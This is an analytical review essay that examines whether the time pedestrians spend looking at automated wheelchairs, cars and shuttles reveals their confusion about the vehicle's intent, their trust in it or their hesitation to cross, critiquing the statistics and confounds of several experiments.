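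The order of the two halves raises a similar problem. Manual encounters always came first, because people are used to vehicles with drivers and automated ones are new to them. This is realistic, but differences between the halves may come from the order. By the second half, participants had already walked the same path 20 times and might have been paying less attention, which would make their longer looks at the automated wheelchair stronger evidence that automation had an effect. They might equally have become more alert because something had changed. An experiment would need to have half the participants meet the automated wheelchair first to separate the effect of order from that of automation.

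Since participants gave their ratings after each encounter, looking could also have influenced the ratings. A participant who remembers staring at the wheelchair may conclude that she must have been confused and choose her rating accordingly, which would make the correlation stronger than the true link. Hindsight can also weaken the correlation by raising a rating, as when a long, puzzling approach gets a 4 because the wheelchair stopped politely. These data cannot show which effect was larger.

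### Why the link was weaker when someone was driving

In the interviews, most participants said they had not paid much attention to the manual wheelchair because somebody was sitting in it, and they assumed the driver would avoid them even if they did not understand where it was going. Liu and colleagues concluded that trust in the driver had affected the encounter.

The bunching of participants' ratings explains little of the gap between the two correlations, −0.53 for the automated wheelchair and −0.19 for the manual one. Correlations shrink when most answers are similar, and participants understood the manual wheelchair most of the time. But in the follow-up's data, its ratings were spread almost as widely as the automated wheelchair's, with standard deviations of 0.9 and 1.0. By the usual correction, a difference that small would bring −0.53 only to about −0.48.

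The participants' own explanation deserves to be taken seriously. It implies that confusion makes pedestrians look longer only when they feel responsible for avoiding the vehicle. A pedestrian who trusts the vehicle to avoid her can look away while still confused about its intent, so her short look doesn't suggest that she has understood it.

Trust in the driver does not seem to have removed the effect completely. In the follow-up, the median gaze duration for the manual wheelchair also falls as understanding rises, from 3.1 seconds for "did not understand much" to 1.7 for "fully understood". The fall for the automated wheelchair between the same two ratings is 2.3 seconds, so trust in the driver may have weakened the effect by about 40%. The participants were also relying on an experimenter, whom they could expect not to hit them. A pedestrian cannot assume as much about a stranger's driving,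 and might watch a confusing car with a driver more closely than these participants watched the wheelchair.

In the follow-up, Liu and colleagues speculate that people lose trust in a vehicle as its intent becomes less clear, and then watch it more to protect themselves. This account makes trust a result of understanding, whereas participants in the interviews described trusting the driver whether or not they understood. Both could be true, but neither wheelchair paper includes a rating of trust, so there is no way to compare them.

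The difference matters once people are used to automated vehicles. A pedestrian in a city with driverless taxis may have had a hundred of them give way to her. If she now relies on them as the participants relied on the driver, she will probably look at them only briefly, even when she cannot tell what one is about to do. Gaze duration might then be a better sign of confusion when these vehicles are new than it is later.

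### Displays, instruction and later tests

If the argument is right, pedestrians should look at a vehicle for less time when its intent is clearer. On this basis, Liu and colleagues advised designers to have vehicles show pedestrians their driving intentions, and give clearer information if someone keeps looking.

The group's later experiments show that displays can greatly change people's understanding. Liu and Hirayama hid a driver behind mirrored film in a car and had 32 people cross in front of the car in a closed underground car park. The car never went faster than 8 km/h. After it stopped, a display on the windshield showed the Japanese word *ugokimasen*, roughly "not moving". The message is easy to read but ambiguous, since a pedestrian could think the car had broken down. The researchers therefore gave participants a written explanation and a demonstration before the last set of crossings.

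Participants found the driverless car's intentions easier to understand with the display than without it, by 0.64 standard deviations (Hedges' g), and the explanation added a further 0.44. Liu and Hirayama gave everyone the conditions in the same order, so practice may account for part of the improvement. Their group had already described the instruction method in *Importance of Instruction for Pedestrian-Automated Driving Vehicle Interaction* (2021).

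In the 2025 experiment, the wheelchair's message helped only when it came before the wheelchair had stopped. The average rating of understanding was 3.3 without a message, 4.6 when the wheelchair announced its stop before braking, and 4.4 when it did so as it began to brake. When the message came after the wheelchair had stopped, the average was 3.6, which was not significantly better than no message.

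Both experiments recorded ratings and walking, but neither used an eye tracker. Either would have been a good test of whether clearer intent shortens looks, because the researchers deliberately varied how clear the intent was. The group returned to gaze in *Implicit Interaction with an Autonomous Personal Mobility Vehicle* (Liu, Hirayama and colleagues, 2023), a journal paper that relates pedestrians' looking to their situation awareness and the risks they perceive. Liu, Zeng and Wada (2025) studied how passengers of such vehicles look at pedestrians.

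The best independent evidence comes from a video experiment by Lyu and colleagues, who measured both how much people looked at the car and how clear they found it. When an automated car displayed a pulsing cyan icon, people found the car clearer, decided to cross sooner and looked at it less, as expected if people look longer when a vehicle's intent is unclear. The result is more convincing because a pulsing icon might be expected to attract the eye.

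The shorter looks with the icon do not fully confirm that longer gaze is a sign of unclear intent. The icon also led people to decide sooner, and people who have decided have less reason to keep looking, so the earlier decisions may partly explain the shorter looks. A text label and a roof sensor made people look longer without changing when they decided to cross, so gaze duration also rose for reasons that had little to do with the decision.

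Two virtual reality studies offer less support. In *eHMI for All*, pedestrians divided their looks among the things around them in the same proportions whether or not the automated vehicles had displays. These were percentages, so they could miss a change in total looking time. *Are eHMIs always helpful?* treats looks as a possible sign of distraction. It measures how much of the time pedestrians spent looking at the scene's two automated vehicles went to the one in the second lane. A pedestrian who looks longer at one vehicle may understand it well and be neglecting the other.

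No other group appears to have repeated the wheelchair experiment with a full-sized car, recording people's gaze and asking after every encounter how well they understood the vehicle. Liu's group planned to do so because they thought looking time might depend on a vehicle's speed and their results might not apply to fast cars. A wheelchair at walking pace gives a pedestrian time to look again whenever she is unsure, but a car 15 metres away at 50 km/h reaches her in about a second, less time than participants typically spent looking at a wheelchair they fully understood.

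## Gaze duration as a sign of trust

A pedestrian can understand what a self-driving car is going to do and still doubt that it will manage it. Suppose a car has slowed down and lit up its display, and a woman at the kerb knows that it is letting her cross. She has also read about software faults, so she watches the car until she reaches the other side. Since the car's intent is clear to her, her long gaze may well be related to how much she trusts it.

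Researchers who measure trust by looking time borrow an idea from research on people who supervise machines. A person who trusts a machine feels little need to check on it. Pedestrians check on a car mostly by looking at it, so those who trust an automated car should look at it less, and a long look should be a sign of distrust. Jayaraman and colleagues made the first of these predictions for their virtual street. They treat not watching a car as a trusting behaviour, which they define as any behaviour that leaves a person vulnerable to the car's actions for longer.

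This prediction resembles Liu and colleagues' prediction about understanding, because Jayaraman's group expects people to trust an agent less when they cannot predict it. The two predictions differ once the car's intent is clear. A pedestrian who only wanted to know the intent can then look away, but one who distrusts the car has a reason to keep looking for as long as it could hit her.

### Drivers who trust their cars

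Most of the evidence that gaze duration reflects trust comes from drivers. Jayaraman and colleagues cite driving research in which people who trusted an automated car more monitored it less. *Gaze behaviour and electrodermal activity*, a study of drivers, also found a strong relationship between trust and gaze. The more participants trusted the car, the less they watched the road, the more attention they gave to a second task, and the lower their skin conductance, a common sign of arousal.

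Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek (2025), in *How Can I Trust You?*, put 40 people in a simulated car that drove itself along a highway while they watched YouTube on a tablet. Eight times in each 15-minute drive, participants rated their trust in the car from 1 to 7. The first drive was sunny and smooth. In the second, it rained heavily, the car swerved slightly towards the lane marking four times, and the researchers told participants that half their pay depended on how well they drove. Average trust fell from 5.72 to 3.77, and the share of time participants spent looking at the videos fell from 42% to 27%.

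That fits the prediction, but rain and swerving are good reasons to watch the road whatever a driver thinks of the automation. Trust and looking may have changed together only because the same events affected both.

In the third drive, trust and monitoring followed slightly different patterns. The car twice swerved hard into the next lane for about 20 seconds, then drove normally again. Among participants who experienced this early in the drive, trust dropped at once and took longer to recover. They looked away from the videos when the car failed and looked back about as quickly. For a while, they seem to have trusted the car less than before without watching the road much more. This group had only 20 people, though, and Ebinger and colleagues say they cannot tell whether trust and monitoring really recover at different speeds.

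Several earlier studies reportedly found a correlation between drivers' trust and their monitoring, while others found none. Two studies from 2026 found little or no link between trust and watching the road.

Cai, Demir and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Attention across Automated and Manual Driving Modes*, had 34 people use an automated car in a simulator without any videos or games. Participants rated their trust once, at the end. Their ratings did not significantly predict how long they had looked at the road and its surroundings, but did predict how long they had looked at a tablet in the car, with the longest looks at the highest trust. The researchers interpret this as a sign that drivers who trusted the car shifted their attention from monitoring to something else. But the tablet displayed the speed limit, upcoming hazards and how well the car was perceiving its surroundings,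 so a driver who studied it was arguably still monitoring the car.

In *Driver Adaptation to Partially Automated Driving in Urban Environments*, Nkusi, Schneider and colleagues (2026) had 45 people ride through a simulated city on five different days. For 23 of them, the car announced several times per drive that they had to take over because it could not handle a situation, such as heavy rain or a parked postal van. These drivers trusted the car less than the others did (3.21 against 3.54), but both groups had their eyes off the road about 20% of the time. A warning went off whenever a driver looked away for more than five seconds at a stretch, or for ten seconds out of thirty. This probably kept both groups' glances away from the road within similar limits.

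These studies suggest that trust affects where drivers look mainly when they have something more interesting to look at and nothing makes them look back at the road. The drivers with a video or a second task looked at the road less when they trusted the car more. The drivers with no entertainment and those with a warning system did not show this pattern.

### From the driver's seat to the kerb

A pedestrian waiting to cross usually has nothing as absorbing as a video to look at, unless she takes out her phone. If she trusts the car, she doesn't need to watch it, but she may watch it anyway because it is the only thing moving on the street. The pattern in the driver studies therefore suggests that the link between trust and looking should be weaker for a pedestrian at the kerb.

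Drivers and pedestrians also protect themselves differently. A driver who distrusts the automation watches the road so that he can grab the wheel in time, whereas a pedestrian who distrusts a car can let it pass and then has less reason to watch it. A pedestrian who trusts the car enough to step out will be hurt if it fails to stop, so she may well watch it all the way across. Distrust could therefore shorten some looks, and trust could lengthen others.

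People's general trust in automated cars can also differ from their trust when crossing in front of one. About half of the participants in Lyu and colleagues' video experiment viewed the technology positively, and nearly two-thirds believed that automated cars can keep their lane and improve traffic overall. These views did not fully match how they felt about crossing in front of such a car. That is reasonable, since a car's ability to keep its lane does not reassure a pedestrian who is in that lane.

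Drivers' gaze shares were measured over drives of 15 minutes or more, whereas people took about 3.9 seconds to cross Jayaraman's virtual street. If gaze share rises by ten percentage points, a driver looks for at least a minute and a half longer, but a pedestrian looks for only 0.4 seconds longer, about the length of a single fixation. A pedestrian's gaze share during one crossing is therefore bound to vary a lot for reasons unrelated to trust.

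### Trust and looking on a virtual street

Jayaraman and colleagues measured pedestrians' trust and gaze. The cars drove along a two-lane one-way street at 35 mph. Each participant encountered cars that drove defensively, normally and aggressively, both with and without a traffic signal, in varying order, and rated the cars from 1 to 7 after each of the six conditions.

The researchers then correlated trust with the share of gaze on approaching cars, separately for each driving style and each of three activities. They used a repeated-measures correlation, which tests whether the same person looks less in the conditions where she trusts the cars more. Asterisks in the table mark results they counted as statistically significant.

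| Activity | Defensive cars | Normal cars | Aggressive cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting to cross | −0.07 | −0.24 | −0.13 |
| Crossing | −0.23 | −0.34* | −0.25* |
| Rest of the task | −0.03 | −0.03 | 0.00 |

None of the correlations is positive, as the monitoring argument predicts. The link is clearest while people were crossing, which makes sense because people waiting at the kerb had to watch the cars to find a gap, whether or not they trusted them. Jayaraman's group made three-quarters of the gaps three seconds long, partly so that people would watch for a five-second one. Once pedestrians are on the road, their safety depends on the car stopping, so looking at it is more like a driver's monitoring.

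Even the strongest of these correlations is modest. At −0.34, trust accounts for about 12% of the variation in looking, and at −0.25, about 6%.

The reported statistical significance also warrants some caution. Jayaraman and colleagues calculated 63 correlations between trust and looking, covering seven areas of the scene, and marked 15 as significant. If trust were unrelated to looking, about three would be expected to pass the usual 5% threshold by chance, so chance alone probably does not explain all 15. But the researchers do not mention correcting for the number of tests. A correction would lower the threshold for each test to about 0.001, and neither result for approaching cars met that threshold.

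The sample size is also a problem. If each person contributed one trust rating and one gaze share per condition, there were only two pairs of values per person for each driving style. With 30 people, a repeated-measures correlation then normally has to be stronger than about 0.36 to be significant, and both −0.34 and −0.25 are weaker than that. The significance markings are also inconsistent, since a correlation of −0.20 for looking at the traffic light has an asterisk but one of −0.24 for looking at normal cars while waiting does not. Different amounts of missing data could explain some of this, but it is safer to treat the two significant results as suggestive.

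### Looking straight ahead

People who trusted the cars more spent more of their time looking straight ahead, at the crosswalk and the buildings across the street, and this kind of look matched trust more closely than any other. While people were waiting, the correlations were 0.24, 0.42 and 0.27 for defensive, normal and aggressive cars, and Jayaraman's group counted all three as significant. The only correlations in the study to reach the 0.001 level were two for this kind of look, both with normal cars.

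The gaze shares for all seven areas add up to 100%, so people who look ahead more must look less at something else. In the study by Jayaraman and colleagues, this was not mainly the cars, although they take staring ahead as a sign that people were not monitoring the cars. Trusting people looked less at the sky, the buildings along the street and the road away from the crosswalk, with correlations of −0.15, −0.32 and −0.31 while waiting. The corresponding figures for approaching cars were −0.07, −0.24 and −0.13.

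Distrustful people may therefore have glanced around the whole scene more, perhaps searching for danger, without looking at the cars for much longer. A measure that counts only glances at the vehicle would miss most of that. A simpler explanation is that half of the conditions had a pedestrian light on the far side of the road, and anyone waiting for it to change would naturally face straight ahead.

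### What the traffic signal may have done

Within one driving style, each participant rated their trust twice, once with a traffic signal and once without. Any link between trust and gaze duration within that style therefore depends on what changed when the signal was present.

Across the whole experiment, trust had a correlation of 0.33 with the presence of a signal, about as strong as its strongest correlation with looking at the cars. The signal probably also reduced looking, because pedestrians have less need to watch traffic held back by a red light. Earlier research that Jayaraman and colleagues review found that pedestrians looked at vehicles more at crossings without a signal.

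A perfect repeated-measures correlation would not show that trust affects looking. Suppose that adding a signal raised everyone's trust by exactly one point and cut everyone's looking by exactly five percentage points. The correlation would be −1, but the signal itself might have made people look less, even if they had trusted the cars no more than before.

The actual correlations were far from −1, so people must have reacted to the signal in different ways. It would be useful to know whether the people whose trust rose most were also those whose looking fell most. The published tables don't show this, because Jayaraman's group reports gaze shares for each driving style but not separately for conditions with and without a signal. The researchers released their data, so someone could check.

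In the same analysis, the traffic light and the pedestrian light raise doubts about how the correlations were calculated. These lights existed only in the conditions with a signal, so each person had only one observation per driving style, and a repeated-measures correlation needs at least two. For these areas, Jayaraman and colleagues must either have compared different people with each other, which measures something else, or counted an absent light as one that nobody looked at.

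### People looked most at the cars that drove most gently

The comparison between driving styles goes against the monitoring argument. Participants trusted the cars less when they found the driving more aggressive. If distrust makes people look, participants should have looked at the aggressive cars the most, but they looked at them the least.

| | Defensive cars | Normal cars | Aggressive cars |
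|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived aggressiveness, 1 to 7 | 2.67 | 3.44 | 4.24 |
| Gaze share, approaching cars | 25.0% | 18.1% | 13.4% |
| Gaze share, straight ahead | 35.9% | 38.0% | 40.6% |
| Gaze share, checking an empty road | 2.0% | 2.3% | 4.4% |
| Estimated time a car takes over the last 50 metres | 6.9 s | 4.5 s | 3.2 s |

The last row gives a possible explanation. When a pedestrian stood waiting at the kerb, defensive cars slowed from 15.6 to 4 metres per second, starting 50 metres away. Normal cars started at 30 metres and slowed to 7 metres per second, and aggressive cars did not slow at all. At the maximum braking rates Jayaraman and colleagues list, a defensive car would take about 6.9 seconds to cover the last 50 metres, and an aggressive one would take 3.2 seconds.

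By a rough estimate, a defensive car was near the pedestrian for about 2.2 times as long as an aggressive one, and the gaze share on defensive cars was 1.9 times as high. For normal cars, the two ratios were 1.4 and 1.35. If people had given every car the same attention per second, the pattern would have been nearly the same even if trust had no effect. The estimate covers only the waiting pedestrian and ignores any cars that queued behind a slow one, but the ratios match closely enough to make exposure time the most likely cause of the differences in gaze.

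Looking straight ahead is also an inconsistent sign of trust, with the pattern reversed. Within each driving style, people looked ahead more when they trusted the cars more, but across styles they looked ahead most when the cars were aggressive and trust was lowest.

Only the looks at an empty road match what the argument predicts. When no car was in sight, participants spent more than twice as much of their time checking for aggressive cars as for defensive ones. This could be wariness, or the road may have been empty more often when cars sped through, which gave people more chances to check it.

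Someone who measured trust by gaze share on this street would conclude that pedestrians trusted the aggressive cars most. The same mistake could happen in a city where one company's taxis brake early and another's brake late, because people would probably look longer at the taxis that brake early and also trust them more. To compare trust across vehicles that drive differently, researchers would at least need to divide looking time by the time each vehicle was in view.

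Jayaraman and colleagues propose that a car could estimate a pedestrian's trust from measures such as the share of time she spends looking at the cars while she waits to cross. The estimate would be most useful then, because she has not yet stepped out. But none of the three correlations between trust and looking at the cars was significant while people waited. They also propose using waiting time, which rose with trust.

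### A display that raised trust without changing where pedestrians looked

A better experiment would change people's trust while keeping the cars' driving the same. *eHMI for All* came close by adding an external display. Its 40 participants, aged 21 to 30, each went through 18 short virtual reality scenes, six as a pedestrian, six as a cyclist and six as a driver. In half of the scenes, the automated cars had a band of cyan light around them that blinked when they yielded. After each scene, participants rated how strongly they agreed that they trusted the system and could rely on it.

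Average trust across all three roles was 2.97 out of 5 without the display and 3.72 with it. The difference is about 0.7 standard deviations, which is large for an experiment of this kind, and the researchers found no sign that it depended on the role. Even so, pedestrians' gaze shares stayed the same, and cyclists looked at the automated cars more with the display in two of the three traffic settings.

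If pedestrians' gaze closely tracked their trust, such a large rise in trust should have reduced the share of gaze on the automated cars. The result is evidence against the argument, but weaker evidence than it first appears.

One reason is that gaze share was an insensitive measure. The researchers describe the pedestrians' gaze shares without testing them statistically. Pedestrian scenes lasted 28 seconds on average, and the first automated car to arrive in the near lane after 18 seconds yielded. Its light began to blink only once it had stopped, so it could have affected gaze only in the last few seconds. Some participants complained that this was too late. If the light had made people look at the car for one second less, their gaze share would have fallen by about 3.5 percentage points, which is easy to overlook in a chart.

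Participants also had little to learn by looking. Before each pedestrian scene, they read that one of the vehicles would stop to let them cross, and the automated car yielded in every scene. Participants could therefore distrust automated cars in general and still have no reason to watch this one with suspicion.

The trust ratings may mean something different in the two conditions. Participants read before each scene whether the cars would communicate through a display. Those who had just seen the light may have been partly rating the light when they rated "the system". Reading that the cars would not communicate may also have lowered people's ratings. Either effect would widen the gap in trust scores without changing how much anyone trusted the car to stop.

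### Correlations that leave out the key pair

In *eHMI for All*, the average fixation duration on the automated car was unrelated to trust (correlation of 0.004), and the total fixation duration was unrelated to how well people felt they understood the car (0.03). The researchers conclude that quick, efficient checks may have been enough for people to trust and understand it.

Neither number shows whether gaze duration reflects trust. Average fixation duration can stay the same while gaze duration doubles. Total fixation duration is close to gaze duration, but the study reports its correlation with understanding and mental demand, not with trust. The correlation of 0.03 is relevant to Liu's argument about unclear intent, since Liu's group would have predicted a clearly negative correlation.

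The correlations also seem to combine all three roles, because the published test statistics imply about 613 trials, and 40 pedestrians with six scenes each could supply at most 240. Combining the roles could hide a link between longer looks and slightly lower trust among pedestrians. Pedestrians gave the highest trust ratings, at 3.53 against 3.29 for drivers and 3.21 for cyclists. They also had the most time to look, because their scenes were the longest, at 28 seconds against 27 for cyclists and 22 for drivers. These differences between roles could make long looks go with high trust in the combined data.

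In the one significant correlation (−0.11), people who looked at the automated car for longer in total found the scene slightly less mentally demanding. The link explains only about 1% of the variation. The researchers suggest that the car and its display were a helpful source of information. It is hard to tell from gaze duration alone whether a person watches a car out of fear or because watching it makes crossing easier.

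### How often a long look would mean distrust

Suppose the strongest correlation for approaching cars, the −0.34 from the virtual street, is correct and the traffic signal did not affect it. If gaze share and trust both follow bell-shaped curves, then when a pedestrian looks at normal cars more than she usually does while crossing, her trust is below its usual level about 61% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. With the −0.25 found for aggressive cars, the figure is 58%.

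Trust can also be below its usual level and still be high. The average trust rating on the virtual street was 5.68 out of 7, so most participants trusted the cars a good deal in most conditions, and the correlations mainly reflect differences between high and very high trust. Participants had little reason to distrust the cars, which always stopped for anyone in their lane. People who distrust a car might look at it far longer than anyone did in this experiment, or they might refuse to cross and look away.

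Studies measure trust with different questionnaires, which makes their results harder to combine. Jayaraman and colleagues averaged six ratings, while *eHMI for All* used two. *External Human–Machine Interfaces for Automated Vehicles in Shared Spaces*, a review of research on displays, finds no consensus on how to measure the trust that pedestrians and cyclists have in automated vehicles. It reports that one of the most popular scales produces ratings that are too favourable when its questions appear in their original order. Participants may also answer with a future, better vehicle in mind. A gaze measure that matches the ratings from one questionnaire might not match those from another.

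A stronger test would give people different levels of trust in the same car. For example, half of the participants could first watch it fail to notice a pedestrian, while the other half watched it stop properly. Everyone would then meet the car on the same street, with the same approach and no traffic signal, and rate their trust immediately afterwards. If the first group looked longer, neither a red light nor a slower approach could be the reason. The experimenters should also record where people looked when they looked away from the car, since looking straight ahead had the strongest correlations with trust on the virtual street.

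## Gaze duration as a sign of hesitation

Hesitation, unlike trust and perceived intent, is visible, so a camera can record it without an eye tracker. Gaze duration is therefore useful as a sign of hesitation only if it shows something the video doesn't, such as whether a pedestrian is waiting because she has doubts or because a car is in the way. So far it seems to add little, since people who wait longer look longer mostly because they have more time.

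### What counts as hesitating

The most detailed measurements come from Li and colleagues, who had 51 people walk towards a goal on a virtual shopping street while automated shuttles crossed their path. The street had no traffic lights, marked crossings or lanes, so nobody had an obvious right of way. When the participant began to walk, a shuttle approached from 17.3 metres away at 15 km/h. Some shuttles began braking for the participant at a distance of 12 metres, and others kept going. The researchers also varied the angle of approach, whether the shuttle had a display, and whether a second shuttle followed three or five seconds behind. Each participant experienced 12 of the 36 combinations.

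Li's group measured hesitation in three ways. Waiting time ran from the beginning of the trial to the last time the participant started moving before entering the shuttle's path, so it included any earlier attempts to cross that the participant abandoned. The number of starts was how often walking speed rose above a threshold, and the number of backward steps was how often it fell below another.

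Dommes, Olivier and colleagues (2020), in *Projet AUTOMA-PIED*, instead scored when each person started crossing relative to the traffic. Their 60 participants, half aged 21 to 39 and half 68 to 81, walked across a simulated two-way street through gaps between cars. A score of −0.4 seconds means that the person set off 0.4 seconds before the car at the front of the gap drew level with them. Unlike waiting time, this score does not rise just because several cars had to pass first.

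The measured start of a crossing also depends on which body part researchers track. In the same experiment, the head began to move forward about half a second before the foot, with the shoulders and hips in between. Researchers who date the start from the head will therefore record shorter waits and less looking before the crossing than those who date it from the foot.

### More waiting, more looking

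Gaze duration before crossing is the waiting time, W, multiplied by the gaze share:

D = S × W

A pedestrian who looks at the car for 80% of his wait looks at it for four seconds if he waits five, and for eight seconds if he waits ten. His gaze duration doubles even though he watches the car no more closely.

This alone produces a very strong correlation between gaze duration and waiting time. Suppose the share of the wait that people spend looking at the vehicle averages 80%, with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points across trials, and is unrelated to how long they wait. If waiting times are as spread out as they were with the yielding shuttles, gaze duration and waiting time will still have a correlation of about 0.96. That figure would show only that hesitant people were there for longer, though a researcher might take it as proof that they watch vehicles intently.

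To find out whether hesitation changes how people gaze, one has to divide gaze duration by waiting time. Li and colleagues report average waiting time and average gaze duration before crossing for every condition. In the table, each row averages over all the other conditions, and the last column is the third divided by the second.

| Condition | Waiting time | Gaze before crossing | Approximate gaze share |
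|---|---|---|---|
| Shuttle does not yield | 6.7 s | 5.3 s | 79% |
| Shuttle yields | 4.3 s | 3.5 s | 81% |
| No display | 5.5 s | 4.4 s | 80% |
| Display | 5.5 s | 4.4 s | 80% |
| Approach at 45° | 5.5 s | 4.1 s | 75% |
| Approach at 90° | 5.7 s | 4.6 s | 81% |
| Approach at 135° | 5.3 s | 4.5 s | 85% |
| One shuttle | 5.0 s | 4.0 s | 80% |
| Two shuttles, 3 s apart | 6.0 s | 4.9 s | 82% |
| Two shuttles, 5 s apart | 5.5 s | 4.3 s | 78% |

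Before crossing, people looked at non-yielding shuttles for 1.8 seconds longer than at yielding ones. They also waited 2.4 seconds longer. In both cases they looked at the shuttle for about 80% of the wait, so the longer wait would add about 1.9 seconds of looking, which accounts for the whole difference. The gap between the two percentages, 79% and 81%, is small enough to come from rounding in the published averages.

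The shares are approximate because each is one average divided by another. If one person waits two seconds and looks throughout, and another waits ten seconds and looks for six, their shares are 100% and 60%, which average 80%. Dividing their average looking time by their average wait gives 67%, because this method gives more weight to long waits. The figures in the table would therefore be somewhat too low if people who waited longer looked for a smaller share of the time. Checking whether they did would require data from single trials.

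### Waiting for a shuttle to pass

A pedestrian can wait a long time without hesitating. A shuttle that keeps going at 15 km/h takes a little over four seconds to cover 17.3 metres, and someone who decides at once to let it pass still has to wait that long. If a second shuttle is close behind, the wait is seven or nine seconds.

Most people let the non-yielding shuttles go first, crossing ahead of the first one in only 82 of 271 trials, compared with 261 of 266 when it yielded. The other two measures hardly changed. People averaged 1.6 starts and 0.2 backward steps per trial with a non-yielding shuttle, and 1.5 starts and 0.1 backward steps with a yielding one. Li and colleagues describe all of this as reduced hesitation in front of yielding shuttles, which is partly fair. But people changed their minds almost equally often in both conditions, and most of the extra waiting in front of non-yielding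 shuttles was probably just common sense.

The three measures also disagree about which situations made people hesitate. When two shuttles came five seconds apart, people stepped back slightly more often than when the gap was three seconds. Li's group suggests that five seconds is long enough to tempt people out and short enough to give them second thoughts. If gaze duration reflected second thoughts, it should have been longer with the five-second gap, but it was shorter, at 4.3 seconds against 4.9. The likely reason is that more people used the longer gap. In 32 trials they crossed between the two shuttles, compared with two when the gap was three seconds, so they had less time to stand and look. (The difference in backward steps is small, and rounding may exaggerate it.)

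Only the approach angle clearly changed the share. At 45°, the shuttle came from behind the participant's shoulder and people had to turn their heads a long way to see it, while at 135° it came from ahead and was already in view. The share rose from about 75% to 85%, while waiting times stayed within half a second of each other. The paper's text describes gaze before crossing as shorter at 135°, but its figures show that people looked for 4.5 seconds at that angle, almost as long as at 90° and longer than at 45°.

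A higher share of waiting time spent looking at the shuttle did not mean more hesitation. The share was highest at 135°, presumably because the shuttle was easy to look at, but people also waited the least there. Li and colleagues think people were most assertive at this angle, where they could see the shuttle early, committed themselves to crossing and passed closest to it, within about a metre.

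A direct test would compare trials within one condition in which people waited equally long. If those who stepped back had looked at the shuttle for a larger share of the wait than those who did not, gaze would provide information about doubt that waiting time does not. Li and colleagues recorded the data needed for this test, but they collected them mainly to predict where pedestrians would walk next, and they report only averages for each condition.

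### Once people step out

The pattern reversed once people started to cross. They then looked at yielding shuttles for 4.0 seconds and at non-yielding ones for 3.3 seconds. Li and colleagues suggest that when a shuttle yields, people shift their attention from deciding whether to cross to monitoring their safety as they cross. Yielding makes the decision easier, but the pedestrian then has to walk in front of a vehicle that could start moving again.

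The explanation is plausible, and it fits the virtual-street study by Jayaraman and colleagues, in which looking was linked to trust most clearly while people were crossing. But a simpler explanation is that a yielding shuttle stays beside the pedestrian for the whole crossing, whereas a non-yielding one had already passed in about 70% of trials, leaving little to look at unless another was coming. Dividing gaze duration by crossing time would help separate the two explanations, but the published table does not include it.

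The part of the encounter that researchers measure therefore decides which shuttle people seem to have watched more:

| Period measured | Non-yielding shuttle | Yielding shuttle | Looked at longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before crossing | 5.3 s | 3.5 s | Non-yielding |
| During crossing | 3.3 s | 4.0 s | Yielding |
| Both together | 8.6 s | 7.5 s | Non-yielding |

A study that reports gaze duration has to state which phase it covers and how the researchers separated the phases. Li's group counted crossing from the pedestrian's last start, so looks during an abandoned attempt count as looks before crossing. If they had used the first start, those looks would have counted as looks during crossing, and the change would have been largest for the people who hesitated most.

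### Hesitation and trust

The two studies here that measured both trust and delay do not support treating hesitation as a sign of distrust, although researchers often do so. If hesitation were a sign of distrust, gaze duration would be an indirect sign of it too.

In the experiment by Jayaraman and colleagues, participants waited 4.26 seconds longer (95% CI 3.19 to 5.34) for each one-unit rise in trust, presumably a point on the seven-point scale, according to the table of results. The paper's text gives a coefficient of 0.18, but the table's figure is more consistent with the other results, because total task time rose by about 32 seconds per unit of trust, and 4.26 seconds of extra waiting at each of six crossings would account for about 26 of them.

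The researchers used the average trust rating in each of the six conditions, so the result doesn't show that trusting people waited longer than distrustful ones. Much of the extra waiting may come from the three conditions with a traffic signal. The cars' light stayed green for 20 seconds and yellow for three, so someone who pressed the button early could wait more than 20 seconds without being hesitant.

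Dommes and colleagues seem to have found the opposite. In their simulator, automated cars always stopped for a waiting pedestrian and conventional cars never braked. A roof sensor and stickers made the automated cars easy to recognise. When there was an automated car in each lane, participants set off 0.04 seconds before the car at the front of the gap drew level, compared with about 0.43 seconds before when one or both cars were conventional. They also took longer to walk across in front of two automated cars. The researchers interpret both delays as mistrust.

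The participants' answers did not match these signs of hesitation. On a 10-centimetre line from "not at all" to "enormously", they reported high trust in the simulated cars, a strong feeling of safety and little stress, and they rated the cars' behaviour as very predictable. Dommes and colleagues call this a contradiction. They had hoped that heart rate and skin conductance would help resolve it, but 17% of the recordings were unusable and the rest showed no particular stress in any traffic condition.

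The contradiction may come from reading the late starts as mistrust. Participants crossed in front of two automated cars almost every time, but took only about half of their chances to cross between conventional ones. They refused the shortest gaps in conventional traffic, so those gaps produced no start times. With automated cars, they accepted even the one-second gaps, so the average included those crossings. The delays occurred mostly at gaps of one to three seconds.

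At the shortest gaps, waiting was sensible. A car that begins to brake one second away at 50 km/h has about 14 metres to stop, which requires emergency braking at about 7 metres per second squared. A pedestrian can't know that it will stop in time until she sees it slow down. She may trust the car in general and still wait to see it brake, as she would with a careful human driver.

Trust does not explain the difference between the age groups either. The younger adults started later than the older ones in front of two automated cars, but both groups gave similar ratings of trust, safety and predictability. However, participants gave those ratings at the end, after many trials in which every automated car had stopped, so some may have come to trust cars they distrusted at first. Each person met every situation three times, so comparing the first and last repetitions might show whether the delay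 shrank.

Dommes and colleagues did not track eye movements, but if their participants had looked at the cars 80% of the time, as Li's did, a 0.4-second delay in starting would have added about 0.3 seconds of gaze. That is shorter than many single fixations and would be too small to distinguish from ordinary differences between people.

Researchers have interpreted slow crossing in opposite ways. Dommes and colleagues took a longer crossing as a sign of wariness. Jayaraman and colleagues predicted that people would cross more slowly when they trusted the cars, because a slow walker is exposed to them for longer, but in their data neither crossing time nor walking speed was related to trust.

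Other research does link trust to readiness to cross, but often indirectly. In a study by Ye and colleagues, 603 people watched a convoy of automated trucks. Those who trusted the trucks' safety more saw less risk in crossing, and their sense of risk affected how long a gap they wanted. On average, they watched about five gaps before accepting one of 5.35 seconds. The gaps grew from two to nine seconds along the convoy, so people who wanted a longer gap had to wait for more trucks to pass, and their waiting time measured caution rather than indecision.

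Greater trust also does not always come with greater readiness to cross. Ye and colleagues describe a virtual reality experiment by Nuñez Velasco's group with 55 people in Delft. Participants who recognised a vehicle as automated reported more trust but were less inclined to cross in front of it.

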